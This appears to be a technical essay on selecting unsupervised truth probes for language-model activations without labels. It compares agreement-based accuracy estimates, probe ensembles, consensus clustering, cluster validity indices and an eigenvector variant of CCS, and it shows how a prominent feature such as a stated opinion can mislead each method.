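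### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Under the same premises, agreement can also show how accurate each probe is. The statisticians Dawid and Skene addressed this problem in 1979 and were perhaps the first to do so, according to *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014). Their procedure starts with a guess at the right answers, usually the majority vote. It uses the guess to estimate how often each classifier errs, uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats. The result can depend on the starting guess because the procedure may stop at a local optimum.

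Later methods calculate the accuracies directly. In the simplest case, three probes answer +1 or −1, both answers are equally common, and each probe is equally accurate on both kinds of question.

1. Let y be the right answer and aᵢ the accuracy of probe i, and define bᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1. This is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that guesses and −1 for one that is always wrong. On questions whose right answer is y, the average answer of probe i is bᵢy.
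2. If two probes err independently given y, the average product of their answers is bᵢy × bⱼy = bᵢbⱼ, because y² = 1. Since the answers are balanced, this average product is also their correlation, cᵢⱼ.
3. Three probes therefore give three equations: c₁₂ = b₁b₂, c₁₃ = b₁b₃ and c₂₃ = b₂b₃. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves b₁², so

b₁ = √(c₁₂ c₁₃ / c₂₃)

Each correlation is twice the share of questions on which two probes agree, minus 1, so calculating it requires no labels. Suppose probe 1 agrees with each of the others on 86% of questions, and probes 2 and 3 agree with each other on 82%. The correlations are 0.72, 0.72 and 0.64. Then b₁ = √(0.72 × 0.72 / 0.64) = 0.9, and dividing 0.72 by 0.9 gives b₂ = b₃ = 0.8. The accuracies are 95%, 90% and 90%.

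Two probes would not be enough. A single correlation of 0.72 fits accuracies of 95% and 90%, but it also fits 100% and 86%.

Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, extend the idea to any number of classifiers and to unbalanced answers. If s is the share of "Yes" answers minus the share of "No" answers, the covariance of two classifiers is

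(2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − s²)

where π is a classifier's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies on the two kinds of question. With a 90/10 split, 1 − s² is 0.36. A user who overlooked the imbalance in the worked example would calculate 77%, 74% and 74% from the covariances, which is far too low but still ranks the probes correctly. Jaffe and colleagues show how to estimate s as well, by looking at the answers of three classifiers at a time, though this requires independence among triples and not just pairs.

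Agreement can align the probes' signs with one another, but none of these methods can determine the overall sign. Reversing the sign of every bᵢ leaves every product bᵢbⱼ unchanged, so three probes with accuracies of 5%, 10% and 10% would give the same correlations as three with accuracies of 95%, 90% and 90%. Jaffe and colleagues resolve this by assuming that more than half of the classifiers are better than random. That is reasonable for doctors or for classifiers trained with labels, but not for unsupervised probes, whose signs are arbitrary.

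### The same numbers from Alice's opinion

Suppose instead that all three probes track Alice's opinion, which is unrelated to the truth. They match her opinion on 95%, 90% and 90% of questions, and their mismatches are independent. The derivation still holds if y stands for Alice's answer instead of the right one. The correlations are again 0.72, 0.72 and 0.64, and the formula again gives 95%, 90% and 90%, even though every probe predicts the truth no better than chance.

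Intermediate cases look the same. If Alice is right on 75% of questions, and the probes have no link to the truth except through her opinion, their accuracies are lower but their correlations don't change:

| What the three probes track | Actual accuracy | Accuracy from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 95%, 90%, 90% | 95%, 90%, 90% |
| Alice's opinion, right 75% of the time | 72.5%, 70%, 70% | 95%, 90%, 90% |
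| Alice's opinion, unrelated to the truth | 50%, 50%, 50% | 95%, 90%, 90% |

The formula identifies whatever shared variable explains the agreement. In the last two rows, the independence assumption fails because two probes that follow Alice make the same errors whenever she is wrong. The user can't detect this without knowing the right answers, because the errors are independent given Alice's opinion and so look independent in the available data.

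A probe that tracks the truth can look uninformative when the other probes track something else. If probe 1 is perfect while probes 2 and 3 follow Alice's unrelated opinion, c₁₂ and c₁₃ are both zero and the formula gives b₁ = 0. The user would conclude that the only truth probe performs no better than chance and reject it.

Some violations of independence can be detected. If c₁₂ and c₁₃ are 0.8 and c₂₃ is 0.6, the formula gives probe 1 an accuracy of 102%, which is impossible. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) describes a subtler sign. Accuracy on a finite test is always a fraction, such as 95 out of 100, so if the solution for independent classifiers contains a square root that doesn't simplify to a fraction, the errors were not exactly independent on that test. The worked example passes this check because √0.81 is exactly 0.9, but it would fail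 if c₂₃ were 0.66.

This check is very strict, because even independent probes will usually share slightly more or fewer errors than expected by chance. It also can't distinguish truth from opinion, because the Alice probes in the example produce the same square root as the truth probes.

Independence can fail even when every probe tracks the truth, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose every probe is right on the easy half of the questions and guesses independently on the hard half. Each has an accuracy of 75%, and each pair has a correlation of 0.5. The formula gives b = √0.5 ≈ 0.71, which overestimates the accuracy as about 85%. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for difficulty. This is a serious omission for truth probes, since all the probes read the same model, and a question the model can't answer is likely to be hard for all of them.

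### When some probes share another target

In practice, some candidates will probably track truth and others something else. Parisi and colleagues analysed a similar case, in which some classifiers share a target other than the true labels. They call such a group a "cartel", imagining an interest group that tries to sway a vote, but the mathematics also applies to probes that happen to follow one opinion.

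They correct the diagonal of the classifiers' covariance matrix, then use the matrix's leading eigenvector as the weights in a vote. This eigenvector is the single pattern of weights that best accounts for the covariances. When the classifiers are independent given the truth, the weights are proportional to 2π − 1, so more accurate classifiers count for more.

If the cartel's target is unrelated to the truth, the matrix contains two separate patterns, and the leading eigenvector follows the stronger one. With balanced answers, a group's strength is the sum of b² over its members, where b measures how well each member tracks the group's target. With enough questions, the method gives the weaker group no weight.

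Weighted voting has an advantage over majority voting as long as the truth probes are the stronger group. In simulations with 100 classifiers and 600 questions, the weighted vote was nearly perfect when 20% of the classifiers belonged to a cartel, while the majority vote was far from perfect. Every method failed when the cartel grew too large.

The method can favor the cartel even when it is a minority. Ten truth probes that are 90% accurate have a strength of 10 × 0.8² = 6.4. Seven probes that match Alice's opinion on 98% of questions have a strength of 7 × 0.96² ≈ 6.45, so the method would choose the seven over the ten. Such an imbalance seems quite plausible, because an opinion stated in the prompt is probably easier to read from the activations than the answer to a difficult question.

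Parisi and colleagues also tested their method on 17 real datasets, using 33 standard machine-learning algorithms as classifiers. It usually did better than most of the individual algorithms. But each algorithm had learned from labelled examples of the task, so the right answer was the obvious thing for their predictions to have in common. Unsupervised probes don't learn from labels, so these results don't carry over to them.

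### CCS and principal components agree more than expected

Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers of CCS and CRC-TPC on several datasets and models, averaging over ten CCS seeds. If two methods with accuracies a₁ and a₂ made independent errors, they would agree on a share

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

of the questions, which is 68% for two methods with an accuracy of 80%. The actual agreement was higher than this in every case.

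Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the consistency requirement in CCS has little effect, since a method that ignores it gives similar answers. This fits Emmons's view that the contrast pairs account for most of CCS's performance. Farquhar and colleagues also conclude that the failures of current methods may predict those of future ones, since two methods with such different motivations already behave alike.

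The evidence for both conclusions is suggestive but limited. Excess agreement shows that the methods share errors, but not why. Hard questions alone could produce some of it, as could the contrast pairs that both methods start from. A future method that used different data could behave quite differently. The two methods also disagreed sharply in Schouten and Bloem's test on the city statements at the full stop.

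Excess agreement makes a vote among methods less informative. Suppose two methods are each right on 80% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%, so an answer they share is right 94% of the time. If they instead agree on 90% of questions, both are right on 75% and both are wrong on 15%. A shared answer is then right only 83% of the time, slightly more often than the answer of one method alone.

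Parisi and colleagues suggest that independence is most plausible for algorithms with different design principles or independent sources of information. Candidate probes usually differ only in design. A user could get somewhat more independent information by training probes on several language models, because a quirk of one model's activations is unlikely to recur in another. But models trained on much the same internet text will share many popular misconceptions, so agreement among their probes would still be poor evidence that a claim is not one of those misconceptions.

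### Ensembles of 128 and 256 probes

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether combining many candidates helps. In a post about the study, they explain that one of the predictors might correspond to the truth even if the most prominent feature does not. They built each ensemble from 128 or 256 predictors, either random probes or the leading principal components of the pair differences, and tried two ways to set the weights.

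**Consensus weighting** uses no labels and adds the probes one at a time:

1. Use the next probe to label the training examples.
2. If its labels agree with those of the current ensemble on more than half of the examples, give it a weight of +1. Otherwise give it a weight of −1.
3. Add its weighted scores to the ensemble.

The negative weights stop probes with opposite signs from cancelling out. But the rule uses agreement only to align signs. It never discards a probe or reduces its weight, and it cannot identify the one probe that might correspond to the truth, so if most of the candidates track something else, they will outweigh that probe.

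The ensemble is itself a linear probe, because a sum of linear scores is linear. With random probes, the directions along which the activations vary most tend to decide whether a new probe agrees with the ensemble. Aligning the signs therefore pulls the sum towards those directions, which makes the result similar to CRC-TPC but noisier. Agreement is even less informative with principal components, because their scores are uncorrelated on the training data. A new component may agree with the ensemble on close to half of the examples, and small chance differences can then decide its sign.

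**Easy-label weighting** measures each probe's AUROC on a labelled set of easy number comparisons, subtracts 0.5, and applies a softmax with a temperature of 0.1. The weight of a probe is therefore proportional to

e^((AUROC − 0.5) / 0.1)

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one that performs at chance, but a large ensemble can still dilute its influence. If one probe out of 256 reaches 0.9 and the rest perform at chance, that probe gets only about 18% of the total weight.

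Both kinds of ensemble add up raw scores, so probes along high-variance directions have more influence than their weights alone would give them. Canavan and colleagues tried to correct this by scaling every probe to the same variance, but this made performance worse in the one test they report, probably because equal scaling amplifies the many low-variance directions that carry mostly noise.

#### Truth against a more prominent feature

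Most of the experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose the layer on which CCS performed best and to fix the signs of the unsupervised probes, so the conditions were fairly generous. Besides the ensembles, they tested CCS, CRC-TPC, a probe trained on the easy labels, a probe trained on a mixture of the CCS loss and the easy labels, and several ways of asking the model directly.

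Three tests used GSM8K, a dataset of school-level maths problems. Each prompt showed a correct and an incorrect solution, and the task was to say which was better. The researchers added an irrelevant feature to one of the two solutions, chosen at random. In one test, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given the same answer as that solution. In another, the solution had extra punctuation, and in the third, it used a different tense.

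Two further tests used naturally occurring features. LIAR contains political statements labeled for both factual correctness and political leaning, and the two labels are uncorrelated. Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, labeled for features such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. The only guidance in both tests was a prompt asking about one feature or the other.

| Dataset | Feature the prompt asks about | Competing feature | Result for most methods |
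|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Correct solution | A professor's answer | Accuracy fell by over 10 points |
| GSM8K | Correct solution | Extra punctuation | Accuracy stayed within 5 points |
| GSM8K | Correct solution | Changed tense | Accuracy stayed within 2 points |
| LIAR | Factual correctness | Political leaning | Labels followed political leaning more closely |
| Civil Comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | Labels followed toxicity about as closely or more closely |

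The methods did well when the prompt asked about political leaning or toxicity instead, which supports the explanation that they find the more prominent feature whatever the question. The GSM8K results also fit this explanation if the professor's answer is the most prominent of the three additions, but Canavan and colleagues infer the order of prominence largely from the size of the drops. Cluster normalisation had helped in the earlier experiments with random words, but it made no appreciable difference to CCS or CRC-TPC when the prompt included the professor's answer.

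The ensembles of principal components were the only exception on LIAR. When the prompt asked for factual correctness, their labels matched correctness at least as well as they matched political leaning. This is encouraging because LIAR is one of the more realistic tests. The first component probably tracks leaning, while some later components may contain information about correctness that the ensemble can use.

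But the same ensembles did not succeed on Civil Comments, where only bootstrapped few-shot prompting avoided the competing feature. This method asks the model to label examples, puts those labels into new prompts as worked examples, and repeats. A user without labels couldn't have told in advance which method would succeed on which dataset. Avoiding political leaning also doesn't prove that an ensemble finds the truth, since an ensemble at chance on both features would avoid it too.

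#### Unbalanced training sets and questions without answers

On GSM8K, unbalanced training sets affected CRC-TPC and CCS in the same puzzling way. On the sequences of computer commands, features such as answer length hurt the unsupervised methods even when the training sets were balanced.

The last test mixed GSM8K solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. It used the larger Llama 3.1 70B. A good method should give confident scores to the maths solutions and intermediate scores to the political claims. Canavan and colleagues measured this with

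relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

where G and P are the scores on the maths solutions and the political claims, and μ_G and μ_P are their means. The denominator is the variance of an equal mixture of the two sets. The measure is 0.5 when the scores have the same distribution on both sets, and approaches 1 when the political scores cluster tightly around the mean of the maths scores.

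Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths solutions, but no unsupervised or easy-label method reached a relative confidence of 60%. If the means are equal, a value of 60% implies that the political scores are still about 82% as spread out as the maths scores. The methods failed in different ways:

- CCS mostly separated maths from politics, which shows up in the formula as a large difference between the means.
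- An ensemble of principal components with easy-label weights did not separate correct from incorrect maths solutions well enough.
- Bootstrapped prompting did well on the maths but ended up classifying all the politically liberal claims as correct.

Canavan and colleagues concede that mixing maths with politics is unrealistic and made it easy for some methods to separate the two sources. Still, the failure of bootstrapped prompting shows that a procedure that builds on its own earlier answers can produce firm, consistent answers to questions that have no correct answer. A user who saw many candidates agree on the political claims could easily take this as evidence that the claims were true or false.

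The ensembles sometimes beat the other methods, but not reliably. The study is a fair test of combining candidates but a weaker test of selecting among them by agreement, because consensus weighting keeps every candidate. As far as I know, nobody has tested a rule like the one from Parisi and colleagues, which weights each candidate by its agreement with the others, on truth probes. Such a rule would probably follow political leaning on LIAR, for the same reason that the leading eigenvector follows the stronger cartel.

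### Consensus clustering

The methods described so far assign weights to probes. Consensus clustering looks at pairs of questions instead. Monti, Tamayo and colleagues (2003), in *Consensus Clustering*, developed it to look for types of disease in data on gene activity. It runs a clustering algorithm many times on altered versions of the data, usually random subsamples, and fills in a consensus matrix:

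M(i, j) = runs that put items i and j in the same cluster / runs that include both items

An entry of 1 means the two items always end up together, and 0 means they never do. If all the runs agree, every entry is 0 or 1. Sorting the items by cluster then produces solid blocks along the diagonal, which are easy to see in a plot. The matrix can also combine runs of different methods. It avoids some of the trouble with signs because a probe and its mirror image group the questions the same way.

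The matrix can reveal a mixture of candidates that an average would hide. Suppose that half of 50 probes track the truth and half track an unrelated opinion. Two questions that match on both features have an entry of 1, two that match on neither have an entry of 0, and two that match on only one have an entry of 0.5. The plot would show four groups of questions, so the user would know that the probes track at least two features. With 45 opinion probes and 5 truth probes, the intermediate entries become 0.9 and 0.1. There are still four groups, but a user who asked for two clusters would get questions divided by opinion.

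Monti and colleagues tested the method on points spread evenly over a 600-dimensional cube and on points from three separate clusters. They ran it 500 times on each dataset, asking for three clusters. The matrix showed three clear blocks for the real clusters and none for the cube.

That check proved too easy to pass. *M3C* (John, Watson and colleagues, 2020) credits Şenbabaoğlu and colleagues with showing in 2014 that consensus clustering can find apparent clusters in data that have none. John and colleagues found the same in their own simulated data, which formed a single cluster. The consensus matrices looked steadily more stable as the number of clusters increased from two to ten, so choosing by a common measure of stability gave ten, the largest number they tried.

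The cube was a poor test partly because it has no long axis, so different runs tend to cut it in different places. Real measurements are usually correlated, which stretches the data into an elongated cloud. An algorithm that has to form two clusters will cut such a cloud across the middle of its long axis nearly every time. Nearly all pairs of points then have an entry close to 0 or 1, even though the cloud has no gap. Activations are also strongly correlated, so we should expect the same problem with probes.

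John and colleagues responded with a method that generates artificial datasets with the same correlations as the real one but only a single cluster, runs consensus clustering on all of them, and calculates how often the artificial data look as stable as the real data. They applied it to seven published datasets and found no significant evidence of clusters in two of them, one on lupus and one on breast cancer, although the original publications had each reported seven subtypes. The original researchers had used other clustering methods in both cases, so the problem of false clusters is not limited to the procedure of Monti and colleagues.

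Users of truth probes could borrow this comparison, though I know of no published attempt. They would compute the covariances of the pair differences, generate artificial differences with the same covariances but no clusters, and run CRC-TPC and k-means on many subsamples of the real and artificial data. If the consensus is no stronger on the real data than on the artificial data, it may only reflect the overall shape of the data, so it isn't evidence that the questions fall into two kinds.

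Passing the comparison would be weak grounds for selecting a probe, because a stated opinion creates real clusters, as it did in Chinchilla's activations. Nor should a probe be rejected just because it fails. If a model is nearly certain of some answers, fairly confident of others and unsure of the rest, its questions may form one continuous cloud with truth along the long axis. A probe along that axis would rank the answers well even without clusters.

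## Internal validity indices and eigenvalue gaps

An internal validity index scores a single clustering using the data and the cluster assignment, so it doesn't need the many runs that consensus clustering compares. Researchers mostly use these indices to choose the number of clusters. Most indices give better scores when points in the same cluster lie close together and cluster centres lie far apart. Every probe sorts its questions into two groups, so a user could compute an index for each candidate and keep the probe with the best score. Schouten and Bloem mention no study that does this in their survey of earlier work on CCS, so the application below is a proposal rather than an established method.

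### Four indices for two groups

As shown earlier, a probe's answer to a question depends on the sign of one number,

s = θ · [φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)]

which is the pair difference projected onto the probe's direction. Splitting these scores at zero gives two groups with means m₁ and m₂. The total variance of the scores is then the sum of two parts. The between-group variance B is the average squared distance from each question's group mean to the overall mean. The within-group variance W is the average squared distance from each question's score to its own group mean.

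The Calinski–Harabasz index, also called the variance ratio criterion, compares the two parts. For two groups and n questions it is

CH = (n − 2) × B / W

Higher is better. If all candidates answer the same questions, n is constant and only the ratio B/W matters.

The Davies–Bouldin index compares the spread of the groups with the distance between them:

DB = (S₁ + S₂) / |m₁ − m₂|

Here S₁ and S₂ are the root-mean-square distances of each group's scores from that group's mean, and a lower DB is better. If the groups have equal sizes and spreads, DB equals √(W/B), so it ranks probes in the same order as Calinski–Harabasz.

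The silhouette index works with individual questions. For each one, let a be its average distance to the other questions in its group and b its average distance to the questions in the other group. Its silhouette is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

and the index is the average over all questions. It runs from −1 to 1. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.5 indicates a reasonable clustering and one above 0.7 a strong clustering.

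Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, introduced the gap statistic, which has a baseline built in:

Gap(k) = E*[log Wₖ] − log Wₖ

Wₖ is the within-group variance after an algorithm divides the data into k groups, and E* is the average over artificial reference datasets without clusters, usually spread evenly over the range of the real data. If Gap(2) is clearly larger than Gap(1), splitting the real data in two reduces the variance more than splitting the reference data does.

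The first three indices can also be computed in the full space of pair differences instead of along one direction, but they work badly there when activations have thousands of dimensions. Suppose two groups are centered at +3 and −3 along one direction with a standard deviation of 1, and 1,000 other directions contain only noise with the same standard deviation. The groups hardly overlap along the first direction, but their silhouette in the full space is only about 0.01 because the noise makes all distances nearly equal.

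Calinski–Harabasz has a further problem in the full space. The total variance is the same for every labelling, so the labelling with the highest B/W is the one with the lowest W, and k-means also minimises W. In the earlier example of four groups at the corners of a rectangle, with opinion at ±1.1 and truth at ±1, B/W is 1.21 for the split by opinion and 0.83 for the split by truth. The index therefore wrongly favours the split by opinion, as k-means does.

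### Scoring one direction at a time

Suppose one candidate probe tracks a rival feature, such as an opinion, and its scores form two equally large bell curves centred on +3 and −3, each with a standard deviation of 1. A second candidate tracks truth, and its curves have the same spread but are centred on +1 and −1. A third probe's scores form a single bell curve around zero.

All three distributions are symmetric, so the group means after the split are +M and −M, where M is the average size of a score regardless of its sign. B is therefore M², and W is the total variance minus M². For the truth probe, the total variance is 1² + 1² = 2 and M is about 1.167, which gives B = 1.36, W = 0.64 and a ratio of 2.1. The table adds a fourth case, in which the scores lie evenly between −1 and 1:

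| Scores along the direction | B | W | B/W | Davies–Bouldin | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival feature, groups at ±3 | 9.00 | 1.00 | 9.0 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Truth, groups at ±1 | 1.36 | 0.64 | 2.1 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| One bell curve, no groups | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.75 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Evenly spread, no groups | 0.25 | 0.08 | 3.0 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

All three indices rank the rival feature far above truth. The rival wins in this example because it is more prominent, but the indices measure separation relative to noise, so a less prominent feature can win if its groups are tight enough. A feature with groups at ±1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 would have a ratio of 25 and beat the rival. Measuring separation relative to noise is better than choosing the direction with the most variance, but it would not have helped with the random words "Banana" and "Shed", because those words should form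 much tighter groups than the sentiment of the reviews.

The rows without groups show that the raw values need a baseline. A single bell curve has a ratio of 1.75 and a silhouette of 0.55, which is reasonable by the rule of thumb. The values for the truth probe, which is right on 84% of questions, are only slightly better. Scores spread evenly over an interval have no groups either, but their values are better than the truth probe's on all three indices.

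The split itself inflates the ratio. The two curves, centred at ±1, overlap so much that they merge into one flat-topped hump. Splitting at zero puts 16% of the questions in the wrong group, and because their scores are close to others in that group, the groups look tighter than they are. Grouping the same scores by the correct answers would make both B and W equal to 1, for a ratio of only 1.0, so the index scores the probe's labelling more than twice as high as the correct labelling.

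### Choosing a baseline

The gap statistic uses evenly spread data as its baseline, which can lead a user to reject the truth probe. Splitting evenly spread data in the middle divides the variance by 4, while splitting the probe's scores divides it by 1 + B/W. Leaving aside a small allowance for simulation error, the gap statistic therefore favours two groups over one only when B/W is above 3. The rival feature passes easily at 9.0, but truth fails at 2.1, so the user would conclude that the truth probe's scores contain only one group.

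With a bell curve as the reference, the threshold falls from 3 to 1.75 and truth passes. The result therefore depends on how the user expects scores without groups to be distributed. Chang and colleagues point out that many unsupervised tasks have no null distribution for comparison. A bell curve is a fairly natural choice for pair differences, because a projection adds up thousands of activations. The artificial data of John and colleagues would also produce a bell curve if they came from a multivariate normal distribution. But real scores could easily be somewhat flatter than a bell curve, which raises the ratio, or have heavier tails, which lowers it.

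B/W is also subject to sampling error. For a bell curve, its standard error is about 2.6 divided by the square root of the number of questions. With 600 questions it is about 0.10, so a user could tell 2.1 from 1.75. With 100 questions it is 0.26, and the same difference could easily be due to chance.

The index barely separates less accurate probes from the baseline. If two equal bell curves overlap so much that the best split is right on 70% of questions, the ratio is 1.80, only 0.05 above the baseline. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take more than 12,000 questions, and even then a slight flattening of the curve would explain it just as well. Many CCS probes are about that accurate, so rejecting every probe with a ratio near 1.75 would discard useful ones.

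An uneven mix of answers would make false rejection even more likely, because it shrinks the variance along the truth direction but not along the direction of a balanced opinion.

A user should also compute the index on fresh pairs, because a probe that has memorised a random labelling can have a W of zero on its training pairs, and therefore an infinite ratio.

### How the indices do on data with known clusters

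Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025), in *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited*, tested 26 internal indices on 16,177 new artificial datasets with known clusters. They produced candidate clusterings with eight algorithms and ranked the candidates by how well they matched the known clusters. They then checked how often each index ranked the best candidate first, and how closely its full ranking agreed with the one based on the known clusters.

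One of their tests resembles the choice between probes, because all the candidates had the same number of clusters. It used 12,647 of the datasets. The two percentages below are the shares of cases in which the index picked the best candidate, and the other columns give average rank correlations, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Index | Best pick, right number of clusters | Best pick, 30% too few clusters | Correlation, all data | Correlation, overlapping clusters | Correlation, over 25 dimensions |
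|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-biserial | 60% | 54% | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Silhouette | 56% | 34% | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Calinski–Harabasz | 54% | 36% | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Davies–Bouldin | 29% | 8% | 0.24 | −0.05 | −0.04 |

The point-biserial index, which did best, is the correlation between the distance separating two points and whether they belong to different clusters.

Probes usually resemble the harder cases. Their groups overlap, and if the activations represent both truth and an opinion, there are four groups rather than two. The silhouette and Davies–Bouldin indices did poorly under those conditions. Calinski–Harabasz did better when the clusters overlapped, but with too few clusters it still missed the best candidate about two-thirds of the time. Scoring one direction at a time should avoid many of the problems with high dimensions, but not the overlap.

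The ranking of the indices also depends on how researchers test them. When the number of clusters varied, the silhouette index picked the best candidate more often than any other index, 57% of the time. When Simpson and colleagues built the candidates by altering the known clusters step by step, the silhouette index ranked eleventh in one version of the test and fourteenth in the other. They left out the gap statistic because it is designed to find the number of clusters and cannot compare arbitrary candidates. For a probe, the gap statistic is better suited to testing whether there are two groups than to choosing between two ways of forming them.

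The indices have further problems on real data. Wycik and colleagues explain that the silhouette index favours compact, roughly spherical clusters, that Calinski–Harabasz targets spherical clusters with minimum variance, and that Davies–Bouldin assumes clusters become less dense away from their centres. In the studies they review, Calinski–Harabasz and Davies–Bouldin tended to find too few groups of cells in genetic data. The gap statistic greatly overestimated the number of groups in cancer data, although it had usually outperformed other methods in Tibshirani and colleagues' original simulations.

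Simpson and colleagues count an index as successful if it recovers the known clusters, which is fair for clustering. But a stated opinion also creates real clusters, so an index that passed all of these tests could still choose the wrong probe.

### Choosing outlier detectors without labels

Research on outlier detection offers a closer precedent. An outlier detector scores how unusual each data point is, much as a probe scores each question, and users often have many detectors but no labels to test them with. In *The Need for Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues compared methods for choosing among 297 detectors on each of 39 datasets. The detectors came from eight algorithms with various settings.

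To apply clustering indices, they divided each model's scores into two groups, the highest scores and the rest, and calculated ten indices on the result. This is essentially the procedure proposed above for probes. Even though they used the true number of outliers to set the group sizes, none of the ten indices did significantly better than choosing a model at random, and two did significantly worse.

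The effect was also tiny. The best indices chose models with a mean of 0.354 in average precision, a ranking score on which 1 is perfect. Choosing models at random gave 0.342, and always using isolation forest, a popular detector, with random settings gave 0.399.

Three of the ten indices, including Calinski–Harabasz and Xie–Beni, selected the same model on every dataset. These two agree because, when the group sizes are fixed, both depend only on B/W, the ratio of between-group to within-group variance. Xie–Beni divides W by the squared distance between the group means, and B is a constant multiple of that squared distance. A user who found that several indices favoured the same probe could therefore mistake one piece of evidence for several.

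Ma and colleagues also note that a model that gave every point a score of 0 or 1 at random would rate as excellent on such indices, because its scores would form two perfectly tight groups. Probes have a milder version of this problem. A steep sigmoid pushes nearly all scores towards 0 or 1, which turns a single bell curve into two tight groups without changing any answers. A user should therefore compute the indices on the raw scores, since the probabilities depend on an arbitrary scale.

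Another approach to the same problem also uses the input data, checking whether high-scoring points are easy to separate from their neighbours. It was not statistically better than random choice, and it took more than 16 days on the largest dataset. Methods based on agreement among the models, including that of Duan and colleagues, did beat random choice, and the better ones chose models about as good as isolation forest. Ma and colleagues still conclude that none of these methods would be useful in practice, since nobody would train 297 models to match one that takes little compute.

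The success of agreement may not carry over to truth probes, because all eight algorithms detect outliers and so share a target, like the classifiers that Parisi and colleagues tested. The failure of the clustering indices seems more likely to carry over, because those indices depend only on the shape of the scores, which contains little information about what a score measures. The comparison is imperfect because outliers are rare and may not form a cluster, whereas true and false statements can form groups of similar size.

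### Consistency relative to variance

All of these indices come from general clustering research and don't account for each question having two halves. Schouten and Bloem developed a diagnostic that uses both halves. They had run CCS from 30 seeds on nine datasets and wanted to know why it reached the same accuracy every time on some datasets but not on others. They read the activations from layer 16 of Llama-2-7b at the answer token and at the full stop after it.

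They first suspected the two-part loss, so they removed one part at a time on the five datasets where CCS did well. The confidence term by itself reached between 81% and 100%, close to the 87% to 100% of full CCS. The consistency term by itself reached only 60% to 70%. They blocked the 0.5 solution by fixing the length of the probe's weights and removing directions without any variation, but this did not close the gap on any of the five datasets.

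On IMDB film reviews, probes trained with the confidence term alone had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations. Probes trained with the consistency term alone were nearly orthogonal to the leading principal components. They had found directions along which the activations hardly vary, so their outputs for both halves of a contrast pair were close to 0.5 and trivially added up to about 1.

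Schouten and Bloem conclude that consistency means little unless compared with how much the activations vary along the same direction. They call this relative contrast consistency. The confidence term introduces this comparison only indirectly, by giving more weight to prominent features.

Their alternative measures it directly. Let A and B now be the positions of the two halves of a pair along some direction, after centring. If the halves are opposites, adding them cancels the variation and subtracting them increases it. Compared with the variance of the halves themselves, the changes are

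E[(A + B)²] − E[A²] − E[B²] = 2E(AB)

E[(A − B)²] − E[A²] − E[B²] = −2E(AB)

The same direction therefore maximizes both the variance that addition removes and the variance that subtraction adds. It is the unit vector w that maximizes −2E(AB), and finding it is an eigenproblem, which can be solved without a random starting point. The best direction is the leading eigenvector of a matrix computed from the activations. Each later eigenvector is the best direction at right angles to the earlier ones, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly the halves oppose each other along its direction.

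The quantity −2E(AB) is exactly the consistency part of the variance that CRC-TPC maximises. The method therefore amounts to CRC-TPC without the two variance terms that have no connection with negation. At the full stop, where CRC-TPC was barely better than guessing on cities and Amazon reviews, the eigenproblem reached 99% and 93%. The full comparison with CCS is below, in per cent, with the standard deviation over seeds:

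| Dataset | CCS, answer token | Eigenproblem, answer token | CCS, full stop | Eigenproblem, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 ± 0 | 100 | 91 ± 0 | 93 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 ± 0 | 98 | 100 ± 1 | 99 |
| Cities | 99 ± 0 | 99 | 99 ± 0 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 ± 0 | 94 | 93 ± 0 | 93 |
| IMDB reviews | 87 ± 0 | 87 | 87 ± 7 | 89 |
| EntailmentBank | 79 ± 10 | 84 | 82 ± 16 | 89 |
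| SNLI | 71 ± 14 | 82 | 85 ± 6 | 87 |
| COPA | 59 ± 6 | 53 | 48 ± 2 | 48 |
| RTE | 54 ± 6 | 50 | 54 ± 7 | 58 |

The eigenproblem matches CCS where CCS is reliable. Where CCS's accuracy varies widely between seeds, the eigenproblem's accuracy doesn't depend on the seed and falls between the worst and best CCS runs. On SNLI at the answer token, for example, one set of CCS runs ranged from 49% to 90% accuracy.

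Prominence still has an influence. In the earlier example of a faint truth feature and a prominent rival that fails to flip in a fifth of the pairs, the consistency parts were 2 and 10.8, so the leading eigenvector would follow the rival. Schouten and Bloem also try a version that divides by the variance instead of subtracting it, looking for the direction with the smallest

E[(A + B)²] / (E[A²] + E[B²])

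The ratio is 0 for truth and 0.4 for the rival, so it ranks truth first. But a rival that always flips would also score 0 and tie with truth. The ratio also has a practical weakness, because with 600 training pairs and 4,096 activations, the activations still vary along hundreds of the perfectly consistent directions described earlier, all of which score exactly 0 on the training data. In the nine datasets, the two versions usually had similar accuracy. The largest difference was on SNLI, where the ratio version reached 73% at the answer token and the subtracting version reached 82%.

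Schouten and Bloem also hoped to separate two meanings of "truth direction": the direction that best separates true from false statements, which a classifier needs, and the direction along which moving a statement's activations makes the model treat it as having the opposite truth value, which an intervention needs. These can differ when truth is correlated with another feature. Sums of the halves should identify the first direction and differences the second, but both eigenproblems depend on the same quantity, E(AB), and have the same solutions, so the method cannot distinguish between the two meanings.

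### What a leading eigenvalue can diagnose

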